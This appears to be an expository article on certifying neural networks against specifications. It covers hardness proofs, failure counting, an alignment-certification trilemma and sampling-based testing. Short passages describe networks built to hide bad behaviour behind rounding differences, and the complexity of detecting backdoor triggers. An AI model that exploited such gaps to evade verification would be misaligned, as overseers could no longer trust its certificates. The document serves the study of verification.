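# Certifying that a neural network behaves correctly on almost all inputs

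## What it means to certify a network on almost all inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program fits a set of examples. Certifying a network means establishing, by a proof or by a test with a stated confidence, that its outputs meet a written requirement. Ideally the certificate would cover every possible input, but this is usually infeasible for large networks. The general problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any exact method to be fast on every network. A separate body of research therefore pursues a weaker goal, which is to show that the network meets the requirement on all but a tiny share of its inputs. Random testing can often estimate the share of inputs on which the network fails with little computation. Whether a method that makes no random choices can always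 estimate it at comparable speed is an open problem in the theory of computation.

### Networks, specifications and checking circuits

For verification purposes, a network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a graph without loops, in which each node computes one number from those arriving along its incoming edges and passes it on. The function is fixed once training stops, so one can ask what it does on each input without considering how the weights came about.

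A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for each input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form, a pair of yes/no tests: an input test that picks out the inputs of interest and an output test that picks out the acceptable outputs. The verification problem asks whether every input that passes the input test leads to an output that passes the output test. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each possible steering action and then takes the action with the lowest score. The specification covers situations in which the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the network's own aircraft is flying fast, and it requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500. (This doesn't even guarantee that the aircraft does nothing, since some other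 action might score lower still.)

Most specifications are partial in this way. People train networks to recognise cats or translate Hindi because nobody can write down what a correct answer is, and Albarghouthi concludes that proving full correctness is unrealistic for such tasks. One can still specify parts of correct behaviour, such as that a slightly brighter photograph should get the same label or that a robot should not turn towards an obstacle. A certificate covers only the behaviour specified. Albarghouthi also reports that he and others in the field think specification is harder than verification.

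Joining a network to its specification gives a single yes/no function, called the checking circuit. It runs the network on an input, tests the result, and outputs 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Variants are common. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses a "property function" that assigns 0 or 1 to each input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds one more layer to an image classifier. This layer subtracts every class's score from the score of the correct class, so the claim becomes "no output is negative". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one competing tool, Agate, merges the network and the specification into a single model before it starts work. The competition uses the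 opposite convention. Its specifications describe counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

Joining the two objects into one circuit reduces the question to how often that circuit outputs 1. The circuit's acceptance probability is the share of inputs on which it outputs 1. The failure fraction is one minus that probability, and the failure count is the number of inputs on which the circuit outputs 0.

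### Threshold circuits as a model of layered networks

A threshold gate takes bits x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 exactly when the sum reaches a fixed threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ.

The gate computes majority when every weight is 1 and the threshold is just above n/2. Other settings give AND, OR and NOT. A threshold circuit is a loop-free network of such gates. Its size is the number of gates or the number of wires, including wires from the inputs, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

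Any single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, and a finite lookup table could replace it, so complexity theorists study how size grows using families with one circuit for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the functions that such families can compute with constant depth and at most polynomially many gates in n. Textbooks often define TC0 with majority gates alone. This gives the same class because, as Tell (2017) notes in *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits*, majority gates can simulate arbitrary threshold gates with one extra layer and a polynomial increase in size.

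*Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (Liu, 2025) describes a threshold gate as a binary neuron and traces the class TC^0 to work in the 1980s that aimed to model the computational power of neural networks. Like a threshold gate, a unit in an ordinary network forms a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear step. A modern unit typically outputs a graded value (a ReLU unit outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise), whereas a threshold gate outputs one bit. Circuits also take bits as input where networks take real numbers, though a computer stores each of those numbers in finitely many bits. The circuit model therefore keeps the weighted sums, the wiring and the layers, but drops the graded values between layers. Because a circuit's input is a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many possible inputs, and one can count them.

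### One wrong gate on three bits

Suppose the specification for a gate is that its output equals the majority of three input bits a, b and c. A correct gate fires (outputs 1) when a + b + c is at least 2. Training has instead produced a gate with a weight of 2 on a, which fires when 2a + b + c is at least 2. There are only eight inputs to check.

| a | b | c | 2a + b + c | Gate | Majority | Checking circuit |
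|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate errs on a = 1, b = c = 0 and nowhere else.

The checking circuit is a threshold circuit. Its first layer contains the trained gate and a correct majority gate. In the second layer, one gate fires when both of them fired and another fires when neither did. The output gate fires when either of these second-layer gates does. The circuit has five gates, twelve wires and depth 3. A single gate that fires when b + c − a is at least 0 computes the same function, but this is hard to see from the five-gate version without working through the cases. Certification is difficult largely because a circuit's overall behaviour can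 be obscure even when its full description is available.

### Any failure, how many, what fraction

We can ask whether the gate fails on any input (yes), on how many inputs it fails (one), and on what fraction of inputs it fails (one eighth). With only three input bits, we can read all three answers from the table. For larger networks, the questions differ in how hard they are to answer and in what an engineer learns from the answers.

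Most verification tools answer only the yes/no question of whether any input violates a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative value. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the network violates this property on 8,951 of 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. A yes/no tool would report "violation exists" both for this network and for one that fails at a single grid point, so the result wouldn't help someone choose between them.

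That example also shows why counting violations can mislead when inputs are continuous. Refining the grid to steps of 0.001 would give about a hundred times as many points, and presumably about a hundred times as many violations, even though the network is the same. The fraction of points that are violations would barely change. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that for continuous inputs, the count has to be replaced by a portion of the input space.

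When inputs are made of bits, the failing ones can be counted, but a small fraction can be a very large count when the inputs are long. One hundred bits, about twelve characters of plain text, allow 2¹⁰⁰ or roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ different inputs, so a failure fraction of one in a million allows about 1.3 × 10²⁴ failing inputs. Conversely, 2⁵⁰ failures (about a million billion) are a fraction of less than one in a million billion. Theorists often limit the count instead of the fraction. Tell, for instance, studies quantified derandomization, the problem of deterministically deciding whether a circuit accepts or rejects nearly all inputs, given that at most B(n) inputs are exceptions.

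A network that fails on a low fraction of inputs can also have a failure that is easy to reach. Baluta and colleagues compare two image classifiers on variants of a given picture. The classifier whose nearest misclassified variant is further from the picture misclassifies a larger share of all the variants within a fixed distance. Which classifier is better depends on whether the threat is random noise or an attacker looking for the closest failure.

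### "Almost all" under which distribution?

The fraction of inputs on which a network fails is defined only relative to a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. The three-bit gate fails on only one input, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, and its failure rate of one eighth assumes that all eight inputs are equally likely. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. If a, b and c come from three working sensors that always agree, the gate never fails. If the sensors behind b and c are broken and always read 0, while a is 1 half the time, the gate fails half the time.

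The input test in a specification also determines which inputs to count. If the requirement only concerns inputs with a = 1, the sensible denominator is four and the failure fraction is a quarter. Counting irrelevant inputs as successes would make almost any network look safe. Marzari and colleagues' "violation rate" also divides by the number of inputs that the specification covers.

Theorems about circuits mostly use the uniform distribution, under which every string of n bits is equally likely. It is the natural choice for mathematics because the failure fraction is then the number of failing inputs divided by 2ⁿ, but it poorly describes the inputs users send. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, and Albarghouthi notes that most combinations of pixels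 are meaningless noise. A classifier could therefore get every actual digit wrong without visibly changing its failure fraction under the uniform distribution.

If the users' distribution never makes any input more than K times as likely as the uniform distribution does, then the failure fraction for users is at most K times the uniform failure fraction. Only a guarantee of zero failures carries over unchanged to every distribution. Any other guarantee is weakened by a factor of K, which tends to be enormous. For a service that receives a billion different 100-bit queries, all equally often, K is about 1.3 × 10²¹, so a uniform failure fraction of one in a million guarantees nothing for users. The service could fail on every query it receives while its uniform failure fraction stayed below 10⁻²¹.

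Alternatively, the analyst can choose a distribution closer to actual use. The method of Baluta and colleagues works for any distribution that the analyst can sample independently. But they note that a deployed network may face inputs from an unknown distribution, and an attacker who searches for failures isn't drawing from a distribution in any useful sense.

### Black-box and white-box checking

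A black-box checker chooses inputs and sees outputs, while a white-box checker also reads the weights. On the three-bit gate, a black-box checker who sees correct answers on seven inputs can't exclude an error on the eighth. A white-box checker can compare the weights (2, 1, 1) with the correct weights (1, 1, 1) and see that the two gates can differ only when a = 1. In that case the trained gate always fires, while majority also requires at least one of b and c to be 1. So the only failure is at a = 1, b = c = 0, which the checker finds without running the gate.

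White-box access makes arguments of this kind possible, though still difficult. Someone must also provide the weights, and the tools must be able to handle that type of network. Black-box methods work on anything that produces outputs. Baluta and colleagues favour them for large networks chiefly because the white-box verifiers of the time scaled badly and could time out or end inconclusively on large real-world networks.

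### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never certifies a network that violates the claim, and complete if it certifies every network that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example of a complete checker, which searches for counterexamples and reports success whenever it finds none. It never rejects a correct network, but it may well approve an incorrect one.

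Many practical tools instead compute ranges that certainly contain each unit's value, and certify the network if the ranges rule out a failure. These tools can fail to certify a true claim, such as that the three-bit gate always fires when the majority is 1. A crude range calculation puts both the gate's output and the majority between 0 and 1. These ranges allow the output minus the majority to be as low as −1, so the tool can't rule out a failure. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

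It also matters whether a certificate covers the ideal network or the deployed one. Proofs usually concern an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single-precision arithmetic and 1 in double precision. A gate that fires when this sum reaches 1 would therefore fire in double precision but not in single. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the deployed one, and they use the difference to build networks with hidden bad behaviour. Rounding also complicates counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could in principle prove a property and another "refute" it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules removed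 the tolerance on inputs and let only exact counterexamples overturn another tool's proof.

### Proofs, statements with confidence, and estimates

The eight-row table proves, without relying on chance, that the gate's failure fraction under the uniform distribution is exactly one eighth.

Random sampling supports statements that combine a limit on the failure fraction with a confidence level. "At most one input in a thousand fails, with 99% confidence" sets the limit at 0.001. The 99% describes the testing procedure, which would mislead in at most 1% of runs. Baluta and colleagues call a sampling procedure sound in this weaker sense, and they allow either answer when the true fraction is above the limit by less than a small margin. For the three-bit gate, ten random inputs miss the failure about 26% of the time, so ten clean results are weak evidence. Standard formulas give the number of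 samples a claim needs.

An estimate comes with no guarantee of accuracy. For example, we can estimate the same gate's acceptance probability from the weights, without running any sampled inputs. The trained gate fires on five eighths of inputs and the correct gate on half of them. If we treat the two as independent, they agree with probability (5/8 × 1/2) + (3/8 × 1/2) = 1/2, but the true acceptance probability is 7/8. The estimate is too low because the gates are not independent: both read the same three bits and mostly fire together. Estimates of this type can be far better than this one, but turning any of them into a proof requires a further argument that bounds the error.

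## Proofs that checking every input is hard

We wrote out a truth table for the three-bit gate, but nobody can do that for 100-bit inputs, so a verifier needs a shortcut. Good shortcuts exist for many particular networks, but researchers have turned logical formulas into networks to prove that the general problem is NP-hard.

### NP-completeness

In this theory, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have fast algorithms. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A fast algorithm can check a proposed assignment, though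 finding one that works may be hard.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is its restricted version, 3SAT. In 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins up to three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, but most researchers assume that none does. This assumption is written P ≠ NP.

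The question of whether any input violates a network's specification is in NP, and its complement, whether every input satisfies the specification, is in co-NP. A fast algorithm for one question would also answer the other. A failing input is a short proof of a violation, since anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it. But if NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

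### A formula turned into a network

To prove that verification is NP-hard, one shows how to turn any 3SAT formula into a network and a specification, so that the network has a failing input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, work through a formula with four variables and three clauses. With shorter names for the variables, it is

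(p or q) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

If the network uses threshold gates and takes bits as inputs, each clause becomes one gate. A plain literal such as q adds its value to the gate's sum, and a negated literal such as "not p" adds 1 − p, which is equivalent to giving p a weight of −1 and lowering the threshold by 1.

| Clause | Gate fires when | Gate stays at 0 only when |
|---|---|---|
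| p or q | p + q ≥ 1 | p = 0, q = 0 |
| not p or q or not r | −p + q − r ≥ −1 | p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 |
| not q or r or s | −q + r + s ≥ 0 | q = 1, r = 0, s = 0 |

A fourth gate fires when all three clause gates fire. The specification is that the network never outputs 1. The input p = 0, q = 1, r = 0, s = 1 satisfies every clause, so the network outputs 1 and violates the specification. The inputs that violate it are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. The same construction quickly turns a formula with a thousand clauses into a circuit of 1,001 gates, so a fast verifier for threshold circuits would also solve 3SAT quickly.

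Ordinary networks accept real numbers, so an input can be ½, which corresponds to neither true nor false. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of that name, put forward the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks. Its construction attached a small sub-network to each input, meant to admit only values near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it also admitted everything in between. For example, the formula (p or p or p) and (not p or not p or not p) is unsatisfiable, but at p = ½ the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, and the construction treats any total of at least 1 as true. The network would then have a failing input even though no assignment satisfies the formula.

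Sälzer and Lange repaired this with a pair of ReLU units for each variable, which together compute |p − ½|. For p between 0 and 1, this reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. They also give each clause a unit that computes max(0, 1 − the sum of its literals), which is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when all its literals are false. For the four-variable formula, the network's output is

y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| + |s − ½| − (the three clause penalties).

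The output can reach 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every penalty is 0. The satisfying assignment above gives y = 2. Setting all four inputs to 0 gives y = 1, because the first clause is false, and setting them all to ½ gives y = 0. So asking whether y ever equals 2 is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. A simple architecture doesn't by itself make a network easy to verify. This network has eleven ReLU units in one hidden layer and a single output, and the specification only constrains one number at a time. Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification is hard for networks in which each ReLU unit has a single input, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, any one positive number and any one negative number).

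The argument for the other half of NP-completeness, membership in NP, also needed repair. Katz and colleagues had used the failing input as the short proof, but a real number can need arbitrarily many digits, and they didn't show that a short failing input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and solving a linear program (a type of optimisation problem with known fast algorithms) shows whether any input with that on/off pattern fails.

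A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and an exhaustive verifier may have to solve a linear program for each one. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, so the worst case for one network is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Reluplex still verified various properties of these networks, because it splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to.

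### Few inputs, narrow layers, noisy weights

Many of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns may be impossible. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this to design a fast method for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, d. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line when there are two inputs. In d dimensions, n such boundaries create at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The network is linear within each region, so the method solves one linear program per region for each constraint on the output. Its running time grows roughly as n^(d+2)/d! multiplied by the time needed to solve one linear program.

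For 300 hidden units and five inputs, the bound is about 20 billion regions, which is a lot of work but far less than 2³⁰⁰. For images of 784 pixels, the same formula gives 2³⁰⁰. The method's running time is polynomial in the number of units and exponential in the number of inputs. This is consistent with the 3SAT construction, which needs one input per variable.

Verifying a deep network can be hard even when it has few inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in each layer. Their networks store a long string of bits in the digits of one real number and read it digit by digit, using more layers for longer strings. This requires very precise inputs. If each input were an 8-bit number, there would be only 2³², or about four billion, combinations to try. Some questions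 stay easy at any depth when the network has only one input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for deciding whether the output of such a network takes every real value.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness does not, in general, depend on perfectly tuned weights. In the paper's setting, an adversary chooses a network, and then independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP with a small chance of error. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

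The simple reduction isn't strong enough to prove this. One false clause changes the output by a fixed amount, and the combined noise in thousands of weights could exceed that amount. Soltanalian instead starts from a theorem of Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m clauses, the highest output lies at least m/60 above the safety threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian adds that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

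### Finite precision

Verification remains hard when networks round their numbers, as deployed networks do. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, with specifications made of linear inequalities, verification is NP-complete in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic, just as it is with exact fractions. The reduction carries over easily because its components use only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable number format can represent.

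PSPACE-completeness appears in a more unusual case. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Alsmann and colleagues show that verification is PSPACE-complete when three conditions hold together:

- the network arrives with exact weights, and the bit width at which to run it is a separate number in the problem;
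- the specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs;
- the arithmetic is fixed-point, or floating-point with a constant number of exponent bits.

Specifying the bit width separately matters because "1,000,000" takes only seven digits to write but means inputs are a million bits long. A failing input can then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so it is no longer a short proof. The exact complexity for general floating-point arithmetic is an open question.

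Alsmann and colleagues say that readers have widely misunderstood an earlier PSPACE-hardness result as showing that quantisation makes verification harder. They attribute the increase in difficulty to the richer specifications. But their own results show that richer specifications alone aren't enough, because verification with bit-level specifications is still NP-complete if the network is already stored in its finite format. That is presumably the case that matters for someone checking an 8-bit network on the hardware where it runs.

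### Properties other than "no input fails"

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses the same methods to classify security questions about ReLU networks. The following five questions show the range.

| Property | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Does raising one input never lower the output? | co-NP-complete |
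| Counterfactual fairness | Does changing a protected attribute never change the classification? | co-NP-complete |
| Backdoor trigger | Does some patch force one chosen class on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Parameter fault | Can some small error in the weights, with some input, cause an unsafe output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The first three properties are universal claims about a fixed network, so they are as hard to check as the claim that no input fails. Detecting a backdoor trigger is harder because it means deciding whether there is a patch that works on every input, and even someone who guesses the right patch still has to prove that it does. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Wurm concludes that no method can decide whether a trigger exists with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary robustness verifier, unless complexity classes that theorists believe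 to be different are equal. The proof assumes that each patch value comes from a finite list, and hardness for real-valued patches is an open question.

When the weights are fixed, a verifier has only linear equations to solve once it knows which units are on and which are off. Weight faults make the problem harder because the equations then contain products of unknown weights and unknown unit values. The class ∃ℝ consists of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm proves that verification with weight faults is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no nonlinear units, for which ordinary verification is easy, and even when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows. The construction requires some stored weights to be used in two places, as in convolutional networks.

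### Counting the failures

The class #P contains the problems of counting the short proofs of a "yes" answer, such as the assignments that satisfy a formula. Marzari and colleagues showed that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. The threshold circuit for the four-variable formula illustrates why, since it fails on exactly the eight of sixteen assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting the failures of such a circuit exactly therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments.

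Counting failures can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Suppose we change the specification so that the network fails whenever at least one clause is false. To find a failing input, we can pick a clause, such as "p or q", and set p and q to 0. But the number of failures is now 2ⁿ minus the number of satisfying assignments, where n is the number of variables. If we could compute this number exactly, we could tell whether the formula is satisfiable, because the number equals 2ⁿ only when no assignment satisfies the formula.

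The exact failure fraction is just as hard to compute, since it is the count divided by 2ⁿ. Deciding whether the fraction exceeds a given limit is also NP-hard if the answer must be correct even when the fraction is very close to the limit. The proof adds two input bits to the original circuit. The new circuit fails whenever both extra bits are 1, and also whenever both are 0 and the formula is true. The first condition covers exactly a quarter of all inputs, so the failure fraction exceeds one quarter if and only if the formula is satisfiable, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the difficulty of exact counting as the reason for work on approximate methods, such as Marzari and colleagues' randomised count, which has a provable probabilistic bound.

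### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses this kind of result to ask whether anyone could certify that an AI system is aligned. The paper gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and counts it as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ, for a stated tolerance δ. A verifier takes the system as input and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal argues that when alignment concerns every possible input, no verifier can be at once sound, complete and tractable (running in time polynomial in the size of the system).

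One of the two barriers Agarwal presents, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, Agarwal bases this on the NP-completeness of verification. For systems that can simulate any computer program, the basis is Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness part applies to them.

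The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. A polynomial-time verifier can query the system on only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will agree with an aligned one on all of them. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so a sound verifier, which never certifies a misaligned system, must also reject the aligned one. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its single parameter θ. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so queries elsewhere can't distinguish them.

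According to Agarwal, the two barriers are independent, and the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. Giving up any one of the three requirements makes the other two achievable. For example, exact solvers are sound and complete but may be slow, and methods that compute bounds are sound and fast but certify only part of the input domain.

The semantic barrier holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP. The result Agarwal cites is about properties that must hold on every input, whereas the definition allows a tolerance. However, the two-extra-bits construction shows that checking an exact limit on the failure fraction is also NP-hard.

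The statistical barrier is much weaker, because its proof assumes that the verifier sees only the system's outputs on the inputs it queries, but the paper's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the one-parameter example, a white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and immediate. It gives different answers for 0.04 and 0.06 without running either system. Even a black-box verifier could query the system at x = 0.05, where the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The proof works only because it chooses queries that don't distinguish the two systems. The argument is correct for a black-box verifier facing arbitrary systems.

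Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trains a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or more on a square region. A method that propagates ranges through the network certifies sub-squares covering up to 49% of the region's area. Agarwal presents the shortfall as the gap that the statistical barrier guarantees, but by the formula that Ferlez and Shoukry use, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so at most 529 small linear programs would settle the question exactly. The shortfall comes from the looseness of the method, or perhaps from the network itself, since its reported 95% accuracy on a grid does not show that the property holds throughout the square.

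If P ≠ NP, the trilemma holds for ReLU networks, because the semantic barrier alone implies it. The claim of independence fails for white-box verifiers, because if P were equal to NP, a verifier that reads the weights could quickly decide whether any input to a ReLU network violates a linear specification.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, every exact verifier is slow on some networks. The proofs construct these networks from formulas and don't establish whether training on data tends to produce similar ones. Soltanalian's theorem shows that the hardness doesn't vanish when the weights are slightly random, but an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks are hard to verify in practice.

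The proofs also concern exact answers, and whether approximation helps depends on the kind. Tolerance in the output value doesn't help much. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that only has to distinguish networks with some output within δ of a forbidden region from networks whose outputs all stay more than 2δ away. The problem is still NP-complete, even for networks with six units per layer and any of the common smooth activation functions.

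Tolerating a small share of failing inputs, by contrast, can make certification easier. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, the corresponding threshold circuit fails on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰. Finding that input may be infeasible, but a certificate that allows one failure in a million doesn't require finding it. Random sampling can estimate the failure fraction however hard the formula is, and none of these hardness proofs rules out a deterministic method that does so equally well.

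## What testing on examples can and cannot certify

If a network fails on a fraction ε of inputs, each random input exposes a failure with probability ε. A long run of random tests without a failure is therefore evidence that ε is small, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is using elementary probability.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the tester draws N inputs independently from the stated distribution, and the network passes on all of them. If its failure fraction were ε or more, this would happen with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The tester can therefore claim a failure fraction below ε with confidence 1 − δ as soon as

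(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)). The denominator is slightly larger than ε, so ln(1/δ)/ε clean tests are enough. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε clean tests.

| Limit on the failure fraction | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Time at 3 milliseconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 3 thousand | 9 seconds |
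| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 2.5 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 104 days |

Baluta and colleagues measured a speed of three milliseconds per test for large image classifiers on a graphics processor. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of tests, from 4.6/ε to 13.8/ε, where ε is the limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests, unless the tester can use a method such as importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and corrects for having done so.

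The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of weights, the depth or the number of input bits, although a larger network takes longer to run on each input. For the circuit with a single failing input out of 2¹⁰⁰, three million clean tests are enough to certify a limit of one in a million. Random testing removes the worst-case obstacle as long as the limit isn't tiny. A limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ requires about 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ tests, more than the number of rows in the truth table.

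The rule only works if the network is fixed before the tester draws the inputs. If developers repair each failure and then rerun the same inputs, passing the test eventually shows little more than that the network handles those inputs. The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution of inputs later changes. A person or program must also grade every output, which is easy for an addition circuit but takes much more work when a person must judge each answer.

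A network can fail some tests and still be certified, provided the tester decided in advance how many failures to allow. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed from 3.0/ε to about 4.7/ε.

### PROVERO

The zero-failure rule often rejects good networks. With a limit of one in 1,000 and about 3,000 tests, a network that fails on one input in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of passing, although it is well within the limit. PROVERO, a tool built by Baluta and colleagues in 2020, implements an early algorithm for neural networks that limits the chance of both wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a network. The user chooses a limit ε, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the failure fraction is at most ε and "no" if it exceeds ε + η.

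A simple approach is to estimate the failure fraction to within half the margin and compare the estimate with the limit. According to Baluta and colleagues, this takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples. For a limit of 10%, a margin (η) of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), that is more than 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 GPU-hours for a 152-layer image classifier. Most of these samples are unnecessary if the true fraction is far from the limit. For example, a few hundred tests are enough to show that a network that fails on 30% of inputs exceeds a 10% limit.

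PROVERO therefore tries easy comparisons first. Its basic test takes two fractions, a and b, and draws enough samples to distinguish a failure fraction of at most a from one above b. The number of samples is

(√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/δ′),

where δ′ is the error probability for that test. The algorithm starts with the widest gaps on either side of the limit, which in this example are 0 to 10% and 10.1% to 100%. A low failure rate in the lower test gives a "yes", and a high failure rate in the upper test gives a "no". Otherwise the algorithm halves both gaps, keeping the ends nearest the limit, and tests again. The very first test takes about 150 samples. The last possible one compares 10% with 10.1% and takes more than 7 million, but the algorithm usually gets that far only when the true fraction is close to the limit. To keep the total chance of error below δ, it divides δ by the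 largest number of tests it might run, which is about 20 here. Baluta and colleagues report that for a true fraction of 30%, their approach needs 4,246 samples to return "no".

PROVERO was tested on 38 image classifiers, of which 33 were networks for handwritten digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and five were large networks for photographs, with roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units. Each query was about one correctly classified picture and the share of its slightly altered versions that the network would misclassify. The tests covered 36,971 combinations of network, picture and size of alteration. PROVERO reached a verdict within the time limit (10 minutes for digits and about 33 minutes for photographs) in more than 95% of the digit cases and 98% of the photograph cases.

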